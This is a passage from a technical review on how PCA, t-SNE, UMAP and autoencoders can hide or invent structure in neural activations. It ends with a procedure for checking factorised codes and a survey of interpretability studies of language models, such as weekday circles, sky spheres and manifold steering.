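- The second against the third gives a curve that crosses itself, since t = 1/6 and t = 5/6 land on the same point. The part between them is a closed loop, so an interval with Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) appears to have (1, 1, 0).

Shinn (2023) described such artefacts in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. In their commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) attribute the problem to a mismatch between the variance that PCA optimises and the pattern that a reader finds most intuitive.

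The arc produced by a random walk is easy to tell from a ring in the full activation space. The two ends of the walk are on average farther apart than any other two points, while on a ring they meet. The first two principal components of an evenly sampled flat ring also have equal variance, whereas the first component of a random walk has four times the variance of the second.

The same tendency can hide joint terms. Suppose that each unit in a layer responds most strongly to one preferred pair of angles (a₀, b₀), with activation

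exp(cos(a − a₀) + cos(b − b₀)),

and that the preferred pairs cover all combinations evenly. Every unit multiplies a function of *a* by a function of *b*, so this is clearly a joint code, with an interaction share of 17%. But the slowest waves carry the most variance, and these are cos a, sin a, cos b and sin b. The first four components hold 78% of the variance and form a perfect flat torus. The products appear only in components five to eight. Anyone who stopped at four would conclude that a layer of units tuned to combinations had stored the two angles separately.

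### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Many published plots of activations come from two nonlinear methods, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Draganov and Dohn (2024), in *Relating tSNE and UMAP to Classical Dimensionality Reduction*, describe both in terms of attraction and repulsion between points. In outline:

1. Give every pair of activation vectors a similarity p, which is high for close neighbours and falls to almost zero for distant pairs.
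2. Place one point per activation in the plane, and give every pair of points a similarity q = 1/(1 + d²), where d is their distance in the plane.
3. Move the points step by step so that the q values come closer to the p values. A pair attracts if its points are too far apart for its p, and repels if they are too close.

Both methods measure mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probabilities. t-SNE scales both sets of similarities to add up to 1, then sums p log(p/q) over all pairs. UMAP treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no probability. To save time, it computes attractions only between near neighbours (15 per point by default) and repulsions only from a random sample of points. These shortcuts change the result so much that researchers needed several years to work out what UMAP optimises in practice.

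Large distances have almost no influence on the outcome. If p is a bell curve with a width of 1, it is about 0.01 at a distance of 3 and 0.00000002 at a distance of 6. With either value, the method keeps the points apart, but the value doesn't determine how far. *Neural manifold analysis of brain circuit dynamics in health and disease* (Mitchell-Heggs, Prado and colleagues, 2022) similarly notes that nonlinear methods in general often discard the relationship between faraway points and concentrate on distances between neighbours.

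The mismatch formula does not include angles, so it does not penalise a projection for losing them. Two orthogonal planes need four dimensions, so a flat picture cannot preserve them. A projection can also lose holes. Li (2026), in *CHARM*, notes that good preservation of neighbourhoods does not establish that a hole exists, and that no continuous map can place a sphere in the plane without merging points. The same is true of a torus, so any flat picture has to tear or fold it.

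When sampling is dense, t-SNE and UMAP plots cannot show whether a code is factorised, because both methods treat the tensor code and the flat torus almost identically. Close to any given point, all distances in the tensor code are √2 times the corresponding distances on the flat torus, so every activation has the same nearest neighbours in both codes, in the same order. Both methods adjust their scale to the local spacing of the data, which removes the factor of √2 and leaves them with practically the same similarities for either code.

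### Tests of t-SNE and UMAP plots

Damrich and colleagues tested whether persistent homology can find the holes in known shapes after UMAP has processed them. One was a doughnut torus with R = 2 and r = 1, sampled at 1,000 points. A plane cannot contain a void, so they also ran UMAP with three, five and ten output dimensions.

In three dimensions and without noise, UMAP broke the surface into fragments. The main loop was still easy to detect, but the second loop was no more persistent than the loops around the gaps between fragments, and no void was detectable. An experimenter would have read this as (1, 1, 0), the Betti numbers of the angle-sum circle, and concluded that the network had lost one of the angles. Extra dimensions, added noise and larger neighbourhoods did not solve the problem. Damrich and colleagues suspect that it arises because UMAP tends to split surfaces and because 1/(1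 + d²) falls slowly at long distances.

The results were better for simpler shapes. UMAP preserved the void of a sphere when given at least three output dimensions. On a noisy circle in 50 dimensions, t-SNE and UMAP plots still showed the loop clearly when ordinary distances no longer did. On the six gene-expression datasets, the two methods did better on average than ordinary distances but worse than effective resistance and diffusion distance. They can therefore reveal a single loop under heavy noise, but if their output doesn't show a second loop or a void, that is weak evidence that the activations don't have one.

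Draganov and Dohn give examples of UMAP hiding differences in shape and showing differences that don't exist. They applied it to a flat sheet of points in three dimensions, to the same sheet with a line of points sticking out at right angles, and to a sheet with strong noise in the third dimension. The three plots looked alike, although PCA distinguished the datasets. They then added 10 or 20 points to a rolled-up sheet, placing them exactly on its surface so that its shape didn't change. PCA gave the same picture each time, but the UMAP plots varied considerably.

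Draganov and Dohn also found 45 articles that use t-SNE or UMAP plots to check whether a network has learned the right features. These articles reason that a good network should separate different kinds of input and that the plot should show the separation. As a counterexample, Draganov and Dohn trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and plotted its last convolutional layer at four moments during training. The network was more than 90% accurate at three of them and only about 70% accurate at the fourth. Their coworkers picked out the plot from the less accurate network about half the time. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time, so the plots may have carried some information, but far too little to rely on. The test was informal, and Draganov and Dohn do not report how many people took it.

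Draganov and Dohn found that they could reproduce UMAP's output with a modified form of locally linear embedding, an older method that describes each point as a weighted sum of its neighbours and looks for a low-dimensional arrangement with the same weights. They conjecture that this equivalence holds in general, and offer experiments but no proof. If it does, two points that are close in a UMAP plot must have had largely overlapping neighbourhoods in the original space, so the plot could support claims about which activations are neighbours. It still couldn't show that a code is factorised, because that is a claim about sums and right angles between distant activations.

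### Autoencoders with too little room

An autoencoder compresses its input into a narrow middle layer, the latent layer, and then tries to reconstruct the input from that layer. Researchers sometimes use autoencoders as a nonlinear alternative to PCA. The encoder is continuous, so it can give every activation its own latent vector only if the activation manifold can be embedded in the latent space.

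Batson and colleagues began by encoding points on a circle as a single latent number. As a point goes round the circle, a continuous latent number has to go up and come back down, so it takes almost every value at least twice. The decoder can therefore reconstruct only one of the two arcs correctly. In the experiment, the network made that arc as large as possible and squeezed the other into a small region around a single angle, where the reconstruction error was about 1,000 times the usual level. This region shrank very slowly with training, and wider or deeper networks did not reduce it.

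The break appeared at an arbitrary point on the circle when the data were evenly spaced, but moved to one side when the sample had few points there. A break in a latent space can therefore reflect which values were rare in the sample, even though the activations form an unbroken ring.

A torus is harder to flatten because you have to cut it along two crossing loops. Batson and colleagues trained networks with two latent numbers on a doughnut torus with major radius R = 3 and minor radius r = 1. Large errors appeared at many scattered points, even in a deeper network.

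Batson and colleagues then trained autoencoders with three latent numbers on the flat torus. Three are enough in principle, because a nonlinear encoder can bend the flat torus into a doughnut. A few networks did so, but more often one of the two circles came out pinched at two points. They do not give the number of runs, so the success rate is unknown. The latent space is misleading in both cases. The pinched version has the wrong shape. The doughnut has the right Betti numbers, but it is a joint code with an interaction share of about 10%, while the input activations were perfectly factorised. The presence or absence of a joint term in a latent space is therefore not reliable evidence about the layer that the autoencoder was trained on.

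Reconstruction error is also a poor guide to how many dimensions a manifold needs. The space of 3D rotations fits into five dimensions, but the error with five latent numbers was of the same order as with three. In another experiment, the data formed a circle tied into a trefoil knot, and the latent curve crossed itself even though two latent numbers are enough for any circle. The network did much better when Batson and colleagues rewarded it for matching the known position on the circle. This method requires knowing the position in advance, and it pushes the latent space towards the shape the experimenter expects.

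Several newer methods penalise changes of shape directly. Topological autoencoders compare the distances at which topological features appear and disappear in the data and in the latent space. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Latent Manifold Reconstruction and Representation with Topological and Geometrical Regularization*, found that these networks preserved the overall shape of three-dimensional objects but folded them over themselves in the plane. Their method first moves noisy points towards an estimated surface, then adds a penalty for stretching that surface unevenly. In their comparison, it preserved the shapes better than t-SNE, UMAP and earlier autoencoders. This method is of limited use here because the flat torus and the tensor code are isometric up to scale, so an encoder that preserves relative path lengths would treat them alike.

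CHARM, the method in Li's paper, computes holes from a graph of neighbouring data points and marks the points belonging to each hole on a two-dimensional plot. Persistent homology also helps to shape the plot, but the mathematical guarantees relate the computed holes to the original data, not to the plot. This approach is sensible because the evidence for a hole comes from the computation, and the plot only has to show where the hole is.

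### When projection helps

A strong argument for projection is that it can reduce noise. In the earlier example of a noisy circle in 50 dimensions, points that should coincide were not much closer together than opposite points. Projecting the data onto the circle's plane removes the noise in the other 48 directions and makes the loop easy to find. PCA can identify this plane because the variance is about 0.56 in each of the plane's two directions and about 0.06 in every other direction.

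Projecting data onto its principal components works only if the experimenter keeps the right number of components. Damrich and colleagues tested a normalised version of PCA that Hiraoka and colleagues proposed for persistent homology. They found that it performed worse than effective resistance and diffusion distance, and they objected that it requires the true dimension of the data, which is rarely known.

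PCA also removes only noise that is weak in each direction. Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues point out that it captures every kind of variance, including the random variability of spikes. Neurons with high firing rates usually vary more and can dominate the leading components, as can variability shared by many neurons. For example, a layer might contain a flat torus, whose four coordinates each have a variance of 0.5, and one further unit that is unrelated to either angle and has a variance of 0.6. That unit becomes the first component, so the first four components contain only three directions of the torus. Averaging over repeated trials or smoothing over time before PCA reduces this problem, though neither is always possible.

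PCA, however, leaves the experimenter few choices, because it needs none of the settings that nonlinear methods require. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of slow, repeating activity in the brain area that contains grid cells, used it for this reason. The population activity followed a ring, and the study defined its phase as the angle of the activity vector in the plane of the first two components. This is safe when other evidence has established a ring, but the angle alone does not show that one exists. For the random walk described above, the same formula gives a phase that advances steadily through 233°.

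Gardner and colleagues chose a good truncation for their grid-cell analysis, because the six components they kept match the six dimensions of an ideal grid module. Keeping only four could have misled them, because the six directions carry equal variance and any choice of four would have been arbitrary. One possible choice is (cos a, sin a, cos b, sin b), the flat torus, which would have made a joint code look factorised.

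Gardner and colleagues also computed distances from the neighbour similarities in UMAP's first step, so fragmentation in a low-dimensional layout could not affect the barcodes. Damrich and colleagues found that such similarities were only modestly better than ordinary distance for a noisy circle in 50 dimensions. The reduction to six components may therefore have removed much of the noise.

### A procedure for checking

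These errors suggest the following routine for anyone who wants to know whether a network has factorised two variables.

1. **Test before projecting.** Calculate the interaction share, the angles between slices and the squared distances in the full activation space. All three are averages or inner products, so they need no projection, and repeated measurements can correct them for noise. If persistent homology requires a smaller space, keep clearly more components than a factorised code would need. For two angles that means at least eight, the dimension of the tensor code.

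2. **Set the number of components by a rule.** The data-science course of SOCR, the Statistics Online Computational Resource at the University of Michigan, lists three. Parallel analysis keeps the components whose variance exceeds that of comparable random data, for instance data in which each unit's values have been shuffled separately. The broken-stick rule compares the shares of variance with the pieces of a stick broken at random. Cross-validation keeps the components that improve the reconstruction of held-out data. All three separate signal from noise, and none of them asks whether a small component holds a joint term.

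3. **Vary the number.** Repeat every test with fewer and more components. On the tensor code, the interaction share is zero with four components, 20% with six and 33% with eight. A share that keeps rising in this way is a warning that truncation has been hiding joint terms. On a noisy factorised code it may rise too, so the corrected value is the one to watch.

4. **Report what the projection discards.** The total is useful, but its composition is more so. Split the discarded variance into the parts due to *a*, to *b* and to their interaction. For the tensor code cut to four components, the discarded third consists entirely of interaction. If the discarded part of a real dataset is mostly noise, two halves of the trials should give unrelated estimates of it.

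5. **Run the same pipeline on simulated codes.** Estimate f and g from the data by averaging, place them in orthogonal subspaces and add noise taken from the differences between repeated trials. This gives a factorised code with the same number of units, the same sample size and the same missing combinations as the real data. Then add joint terms of known size, such as 5%, 10% and 33% of the variance. If the pipeline gives the same answer for the factorised code and the code with 10%, it cannot support a claim that the real interaction is below 10%.

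6. **Keep two-dimensional plots for illustration.** Colour the same plot once by *a* and once by *b*, and state the method, its settings and, for PCA, the share of variance shown. For t-SNE and UMAP, show several random starts and neighbourhood sizes, since a gap or cluster that comes and goes with these settings is unlikely to belong to the activations.

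## Tests in pretrained language models

Researchers don't choose the variables that a pretrained language model tracks or know the full statistics of its training text, so they have to pick two variables, write prompts that vary them and decide which activations to compare. Studies from 2026 describe several surfaces in language models that vary with two variables at once. Few studies so far measure the joint term directly or check whether the model's output depends on the shape.

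### Reducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to some of a model's inputs, such as those that mention a weekday. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits its vector into two parts, u and v, that meet either of these conditions:

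- The two parts are statistically independent, so knowing u gives no information about v. The feature is then separable.
- The inputs fall into two groups that do not overlap, and v is zero throughout one of them. The feature is then a mixture.

A circle is neither factorised nor entangled. On the circle (cos a, sin a), the two coordinates are uncorrelated, but knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other, and rotating the circle does not change this.

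Real features rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores for features in a plane. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations, and is zero for a separable feature. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around some straight line, and is high for a mixture. For weekdays in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the separability index was 0.95 bits and the mixture index was 0.475. An evenly filled circle would have a mixture index of about 0.22, so the weekdays differ noticeably from an ideal circle. Even so, when the 1,000 candidate features in GPT-2 were ranked on the two scores combined, the circle for weekdays came 9th, the one for years 15th and the one for months 28th.

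A reducible feature is not the same thing as a factorised code. Reducibility depends on how often different values occur together, while a code is factorised or joint whatever the frequencies. Two of the earlier examples show the difference:

- The flat torus is separable if its two angles vary independently. If *b* tends to stay close to *a*, no rotation makes the parts independent, so the feature is no longer separable, although the code is still factorised.
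- The code (cos(a + b), sin(a + b), cos b, sin b) is separable if the angles are independent and evenly spread, because a + b is then independent of *b*. With respect to *a* and *b*, it is a joint code with an interaction share of 50%.

Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example of a separable feature, though the two are only roughly separable because land is unevenly spread over the globe. They acknowledge that their definitions are purely statistical and do not involve interventions. To find out whether a model has factorised two particular variables, an experimenter still has to label the activations with both.

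### The mean and spread of a distribution

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) labelled activations in this way in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave the billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model long lists of whole numbers between 0 and 999 drawn from a normal distribution. The two variables are the distribution's mean μ and its standard deviation σ, which measures its spread. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched the distribution.

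They first varied one variable at a time. With σ fixed at 100, the activations traced a curve as μ went from 300 to 700. With μ fixed at 500, they traced another curve as σ went from 20 to 200. If the code were a sum, these two curves would determine the whole surface:

x(μ, σ) = x(μ, 100) + x(500, σ) − x(500, 100).

Sarfati and colleagues fitted a smooth line to each curve and used this formula to predict the activations for other combinations. The predictions did not match the measured averages. They think nonlinear interactions between μ and σ may be the reason.

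This is good evidence of a joint term, but it does not show how large the term is, because predictions from a single pair of curves can be far off even when the interaction share is small. On the doughnut torus, the interaction share is 10%, but the same formula with both angles anchored at 0° predicts (−5, 0, 0) for a = b = 180°. The actual point is (−1, 0, 0), so the error is 4 on a shape 6 across.

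There is also a reason to expect a joint term near the output. A language model computes a score for each possible next number n by normalising its last activation and applying a linear map. For the prediction to be a normal distribution, the score has to be

−(n − μ)²/(2σ²) = (μ/σ²) · n − (1/(2σ²)) · n² + a term without n.

The coefficient of n multiplies a function of μ by a function of σ. If we ignore normalisation, no activation of the form f(μ) + g(σ) can produce this coefficient. The same scores are a plain sum in terms of μ/σ² and 1/σ², so the result may again depend on the choice of variables. If so, the prediction may have failed more because of the formula for the normal distribution than because language models generally tend to mix variables.

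### Hue and lightness

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, applied PCA to activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for a range of colours. The colours also lay on a surface, in this case a bowl-shaped paraboloid, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness as the other dimension.

An ideal version of this shape shows what it would mean for the code. Suppose that h is the hue, as an angle, and L is the lightness, from 0 to 1:

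(√L cos h, √L sin h, L).

This is a joint code because lightness changes the radius of the hue circle. If all combinations are equally common, the interaction share is 2/21 (about 9.5%), close to that of the doughnut torus.

Hue and lightness as separate variables would form a cylinder, with Betti numbers (1, 1, 0). The bowl has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0) because all hues meet at its lowest point, as one would expect for colours, since black, white and grey have no hue. A sum f(h) + g(L) cannot represent such a point without losing hue at every lightness, for the same reason that it cannot represent the poles of a sphere. However, if the sample contains no colours close to the lowest point, the remaining band has the Betti numbers of a cylinder.

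The only evidence for the bowl is a PCA plot. Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, and the model's output changed smoothly, including when it had to name colours from their hexadecimal codes. This suggests that the model uses the surface. The experiment does not separate hue from lightness, because two colours usually differ in both. A more specific experiment would change the lightness at a fixed hue and check whether the model still names colours of that hue.

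### The night sky

Positions in the sky form a sphere, so no exactly factorised code can represent right ascension and declination, the astronomical counterparts of longitude and latitude.

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They used 188 objects: 85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. Each object appeared in 25 prompts about what lies near it in the sky, such as "the closest constellation to X is". The prompts contained no coordinates.

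A linear regression predicted each object's position on a unit sphere from the leading principal components at the last token of the prompt. The regression was tested on one object at a time after being fitted to the others. In six of the seven models, the best layers gave an R² of 65% to 85% and a median error of 12° to 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a constellation's typical radius is 10° to 15°, so the models place most objects in roughly the right part of the sky.

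The positions could in principle lie on a flat chart, with right ascension along one axis and declination along the other. On such a chart, stars at right ascensions of 1° and 359° are at opposite edges, although they are close together in the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich tested for a chart as follows:

1. Average the activations for each object over the prompts, keep the top eight principal components and compute the squared distance between every pair of objects. Squared distances add up over orthogonal directions, so each coordinate contributes its own part.
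2. Compute the squared differences between the same pairs in each coordinate of the sphere (x, y and z) and of the chart (right ascension and declination).
3. Fit the measured squared distances as a weighted sum of these five sets of differences.
4. Set aside x and declination. Because x is the sine of the declination, the two are almost identical and their weights cannot be told apart.

Right ascension then had a weight of zero or below, while the other two coordinates of the sphere had clearly positive weights. This is good evidence against a flat chart in the top eight components, although it does not exclude one in smaller components. Comparing the weights is also a better test here than the interaction share, which is only about 5% even for an ideal sphere.

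They also considered a three-dimensional map that includes each star's distance from Earth. The activations' distance from the centre of the fitted sphere was not consistently related to the stars' distance from Earth. It depended more on the type of object, with constellations farther out and stars closer in. The measured surface is therefore a somewhat uneven sphere. Its exact topology is less certain, because a linear fit to known positions does not show whether the inside is empty. Detecting a void would require a method such as persistent homology, and errors of 12° to 21° would make that difficult with 188 objects.

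It is unclear what the models use the sphere for. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked directly for coordinates, the models with a reasoning mode located most of the stars and other non-constellation objects to within 1°, far more precisely than positions decoded from the sphere. One of these models was gpt-oss-120b, the only one of the seven in which the sphere was much harder to decode. These answers therefore probably do not come from the sphere.

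### Dependence on prompts

The sphere was prominent only when the prompts concerned positions in the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich repeated the test with 25 generic prompts about the same objects, on topics such as their age, temperature or role in mythology. In the top eight components, R² fell to almost zero. With the top 32, the sphere was weakly decodable in some layers and faded in later ones.

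The prompts determine what varies, and therefore which directions come first in PCA. A prompt about temperature makes the model prepare an answer about temperature, so the object's position contributes little to the total variance, though the model may still store it in low-variance directions. Prompts about nearby objects may also create part of the sphere. Neighbouring stars have similar correct answers to "the closest constellation to X is", so their last-token activations may be similar because the model is about to give similar answers.

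Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with a more varied set of prompts and kept the kinds that performed best, which may also have made the results look stronger. Leaving out one object at a time protects against overfitting to individual stars, but not against the effect of selecting prompts this way.

The same problem affects any test of two variables. If every prompt is about *a*, the part of the activation that depends on *b* may be so small that a cut-off based on variance discards it. Prompts that require both variables may produce joint terms that other prompts don't. Experimenters should therefore repeat the test with prompts about only *a*, only *b*, both and neither.

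### Shapes that come from text statistics

Some of these shapes may follow from the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) report in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the time between them. They call this translation symmetry and prove that it determines the geometry of word embedding models, which give each word a vector based on the words around it. The months form a circle in these models, for the same reason that PCA turns smooth data into waves. Representations in large language models matched the predictions.

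The circle persisted even when Karkada and colleagues removed all sentences that contained two month names. They prove that this robustness arises when a hidden variable controls which words occur together. For month names, that variable could be the time of year, which also affects how often people write words such as "snow" and "harvest".

The same reasoning can be extended to two angles. Suppose that a model's inner products copy the similarities in the text, and write Δa and Δb for the differences between two states in each angle. Then:

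- a similarity of cos Δa + cos Δb produces the flat torus
- a similarity of (1 + cos Δa)(1 + cos Δb) − 1 produces the tensor code.

Whether the code is factorised depends on whether the similarities for the two variables add or multiply. If the model copies the logarithm of a product of similarities, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the code has no joint term. This calculation only shows what could happen in an idealised model, but it suggests that the statistics of the text could favour one code over the other.

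Similarity between inputs can also create a loop in the activations that makes a variable look like an angle when it isn't one. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, trained a network to predict video frames of a car in a valley. The car's position ranges over an interval, but the activations traced a closed curve in a PCA plot. They attribute this to the network placing the two ends of the range, which are both visually distinctive, next to each other.

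### What sparse autoencoders do to a manifold

Sparse autoencoders find features without labels by approximating each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions in a factorised code should in principle fall into separate groups, one for each variable, but a sparse autoencoder can break a single manifold into many pieces.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

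- In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the whole manifold and is active everywhere on it.
- In shattering, each direction covers its own region of the manifold, and different directions are active in different regions.
- In dilution, many redundant directions with overlapping regions are active together.

None of the five types of sparse autoencoder trained on Llama 3.1 8B captured the manifolds compactly. The analysis covered only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructing a manifold took a number of directions well above its embedding dimension, which corresponds to dilution. Single directions often responded to only part of a variable. When the variable was the calendar year, some directions responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

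A sparse autoencoder could make a factorised code look joint. The flat torus has one circle for each of the angles *a* and *b*, and the autoencoder could cover each circle with 12 directions, one for every 30°. This would take 24 directions in total, with at least two active at a time. It could instead use one direction for every pair of angles, which would take 12 × 12 = 144 directions but only one active at a time. An autoencoder with a large dictionary and a strong penalty on active directions might favour the second option, and every direction would then respond to a combination of *a* and *b*.

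Grouping the directions afterwards can help. Engels and colleagues found the circles of weekdays and months by grouping directions that point in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues found similarity unreliable for colours, weekdays and temperature, because directions that cover distant parts of a manifold need not be similar. They got clearer groups by modelling which directions tend to be active together and which exclude each other, but they still describe such grouping as a workaround.

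### Changing one variable and checking the other

Interventions can show whether a model uses a representation. For two variables, an experimenter changes the activation along one variable's direction and checks whether behaviour tied to the other stays the same. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives a similar condition, under which two directions operate independently if moving along one does not affect the decision boundary set by the other. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because two directions may influence each other while the rest of the model compensates.

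Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use a circular representation of weekdays to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. They moved the activation for the starting day to another position on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. Finding a circle is weaker evidence that a model uses it, since GPT-2 also has circles for weekdays and months but answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. The weekday questions involve two variables, the starting day and the number of days, but each comes from a different word, so the experiment does not show how a single activation stores both.

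Two studies of manifold steering come closer to the two-variable check. Ordinary steering adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation along a straight line, whereas manifold steering moves it along a fitted curve or surface. Wurgaft and colleagues compared the two for weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how far the output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention. Across the four tasks, the total deviation was on average 2.8 times as large along the straight line as along the curve. It was 0.93 compared with 0.34 for weekdays, and 13.49 compared with 5.21 for ages. Between Monday and Thursday, for example, the curve passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight line tended to skip them.

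Wurgaft and colleagues then tested two variables at once. They assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder and gave the model the words from a long random walk between neighbouring points. The model's activations came to reflect the layout. When they moved the activation horizontally along a surface fitted to the grid, the predicted position also moved horizontally and stayed at almost the same height. Vertical moves worked the same way. The researchers call this factored control.

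An experimenter can control *a* and *b* separately even when the code is not factorised. On the doughnut torus, an experimenter who knows the surface can change *a* while keeping *b* fixed by moving along the circle for the current value of *b*. The experiment therefore shows that the surface holds both variables and that the output depends on both, but not that the code is a sum. To test for a sum, one would measure the shift for a change in *a* at one value of *b* and apply the same shift at the other values of *b*.

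Sarfati and colleagues changed the mean of the predicted distribution and looked at its spread. They started from activations for a mean of 300 and moved them towards those for a mean of 700, with a standard deviation of 100 at both ends. The predicted distribution was much wider than intended by the time its mean reached 500 along the straight line, but its standard deviation stayed close to 100 along the fitted curve.

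Such an off-target change can be a sign of a joint code. For the flat torus, the midpoint of the straight line from a = 0° to a = 180° is (0, 0, cos b, sin b), which still determines *b*, while for the doughnut it is (0, 0, sin b), which no longer distinguishes *b* from 180° − *b*. But the widening in Llama 3.2 may have another cause. If the scores followed the formula for a normal distribution exactly, averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 would give a mean of 500 with the same spread. The scores probably fall more slowly than the formula predicts for numbers far from the mean, which would increase the spread whether or not the code is joint.

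A probe for the target variable alone can miss off-target effects. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test in which one variable had to change while the remaining information stayed the same. As the variable and the remaining information became more dependent on each other in the data, the error against the known correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206, but a classifier still recognised the new value every time.

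### Two counters in ten models

Zhang and Marin-Llobet combined several of these tests in their study of documents that switch language every three sentences and topic every four. For each of the two counters, they found the plane containing the average activations for its three values. They then removed one plane at a time, trained new linear decoders on what remained and measured their accuracy. Chance accuracy is 0.333.

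| Decoded counter | Nothing removed | Own plane removed | Other counter's plane removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences since language switch | 0.897 | 0.426 | 0.888 |
| Sentences since topic change | 0.486 | 0.399 | 0.481 |

In every model, removing a counter's own plane did far more damage than removing the other counter's plane. The same pattern appeared less clearly in a set of human-written dialogues with different counters, where removing the other counter's plane did 12.6% as much damage as removing the counter's own. In four models, the corresponding figure rose from 0.18% to 5.71% as the number of values per counter increased from 3 to 51, so the separation weakened with longer counts.

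Selective damage shows that the two counters are separately accessible, but a joint code can also produce selective damage. In the tensor code, for example, removing the plane of cos *a* and sin *a* prevents a linear decoder from reading *a*, but the decoder can still read *b* perfectly, despite the joint terms. The low interaction share and a test on new documents are stronger evidence against a large joint term. In that test, a sum of one term per counter explained 81.0% of the variance in the average activations for the nine combinations, compared with 78.2% for a model with a separate estimate for each combination. The second model's extra flexibility therefore mostly fitted noise.

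Zhang and Marin-Llobet also added the same shift to the activations for a given change in one counter, whatever the value of the other. This tests whether the representation is a sum of separate parts for the two counters. A full shift produced the intended decoded value in 94.2% of cases, compared with 6.6% for a random shift of the same length. This is consistent with an approximately additive code, at least as measured by linear decoders.

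In the models' output, by contrast, shifting the language counter from 1 to 2 had no consistent effect on the probability of continuing in German or English beyond that of an equally long shift of the topic counter. The difference between the two effects ranged from −0.033 to 0.029 across the ten models and was positive in five. The probability did depend on the position in the language schedule, even when the last switch was equally recent. This dependence was between 1.78 and 4.14 in log odds.

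The models may therefore not use these planes to choose the language of the next sentence. Alternatively, the intervention may have been too limited. It covered one change to one counter, at a middle layer and the last token of a sentence. The models may read the counter from other tokens or have copied it elsewhere by that point. Repeating the shift across several layers and tokens would help distinguish these explanations.
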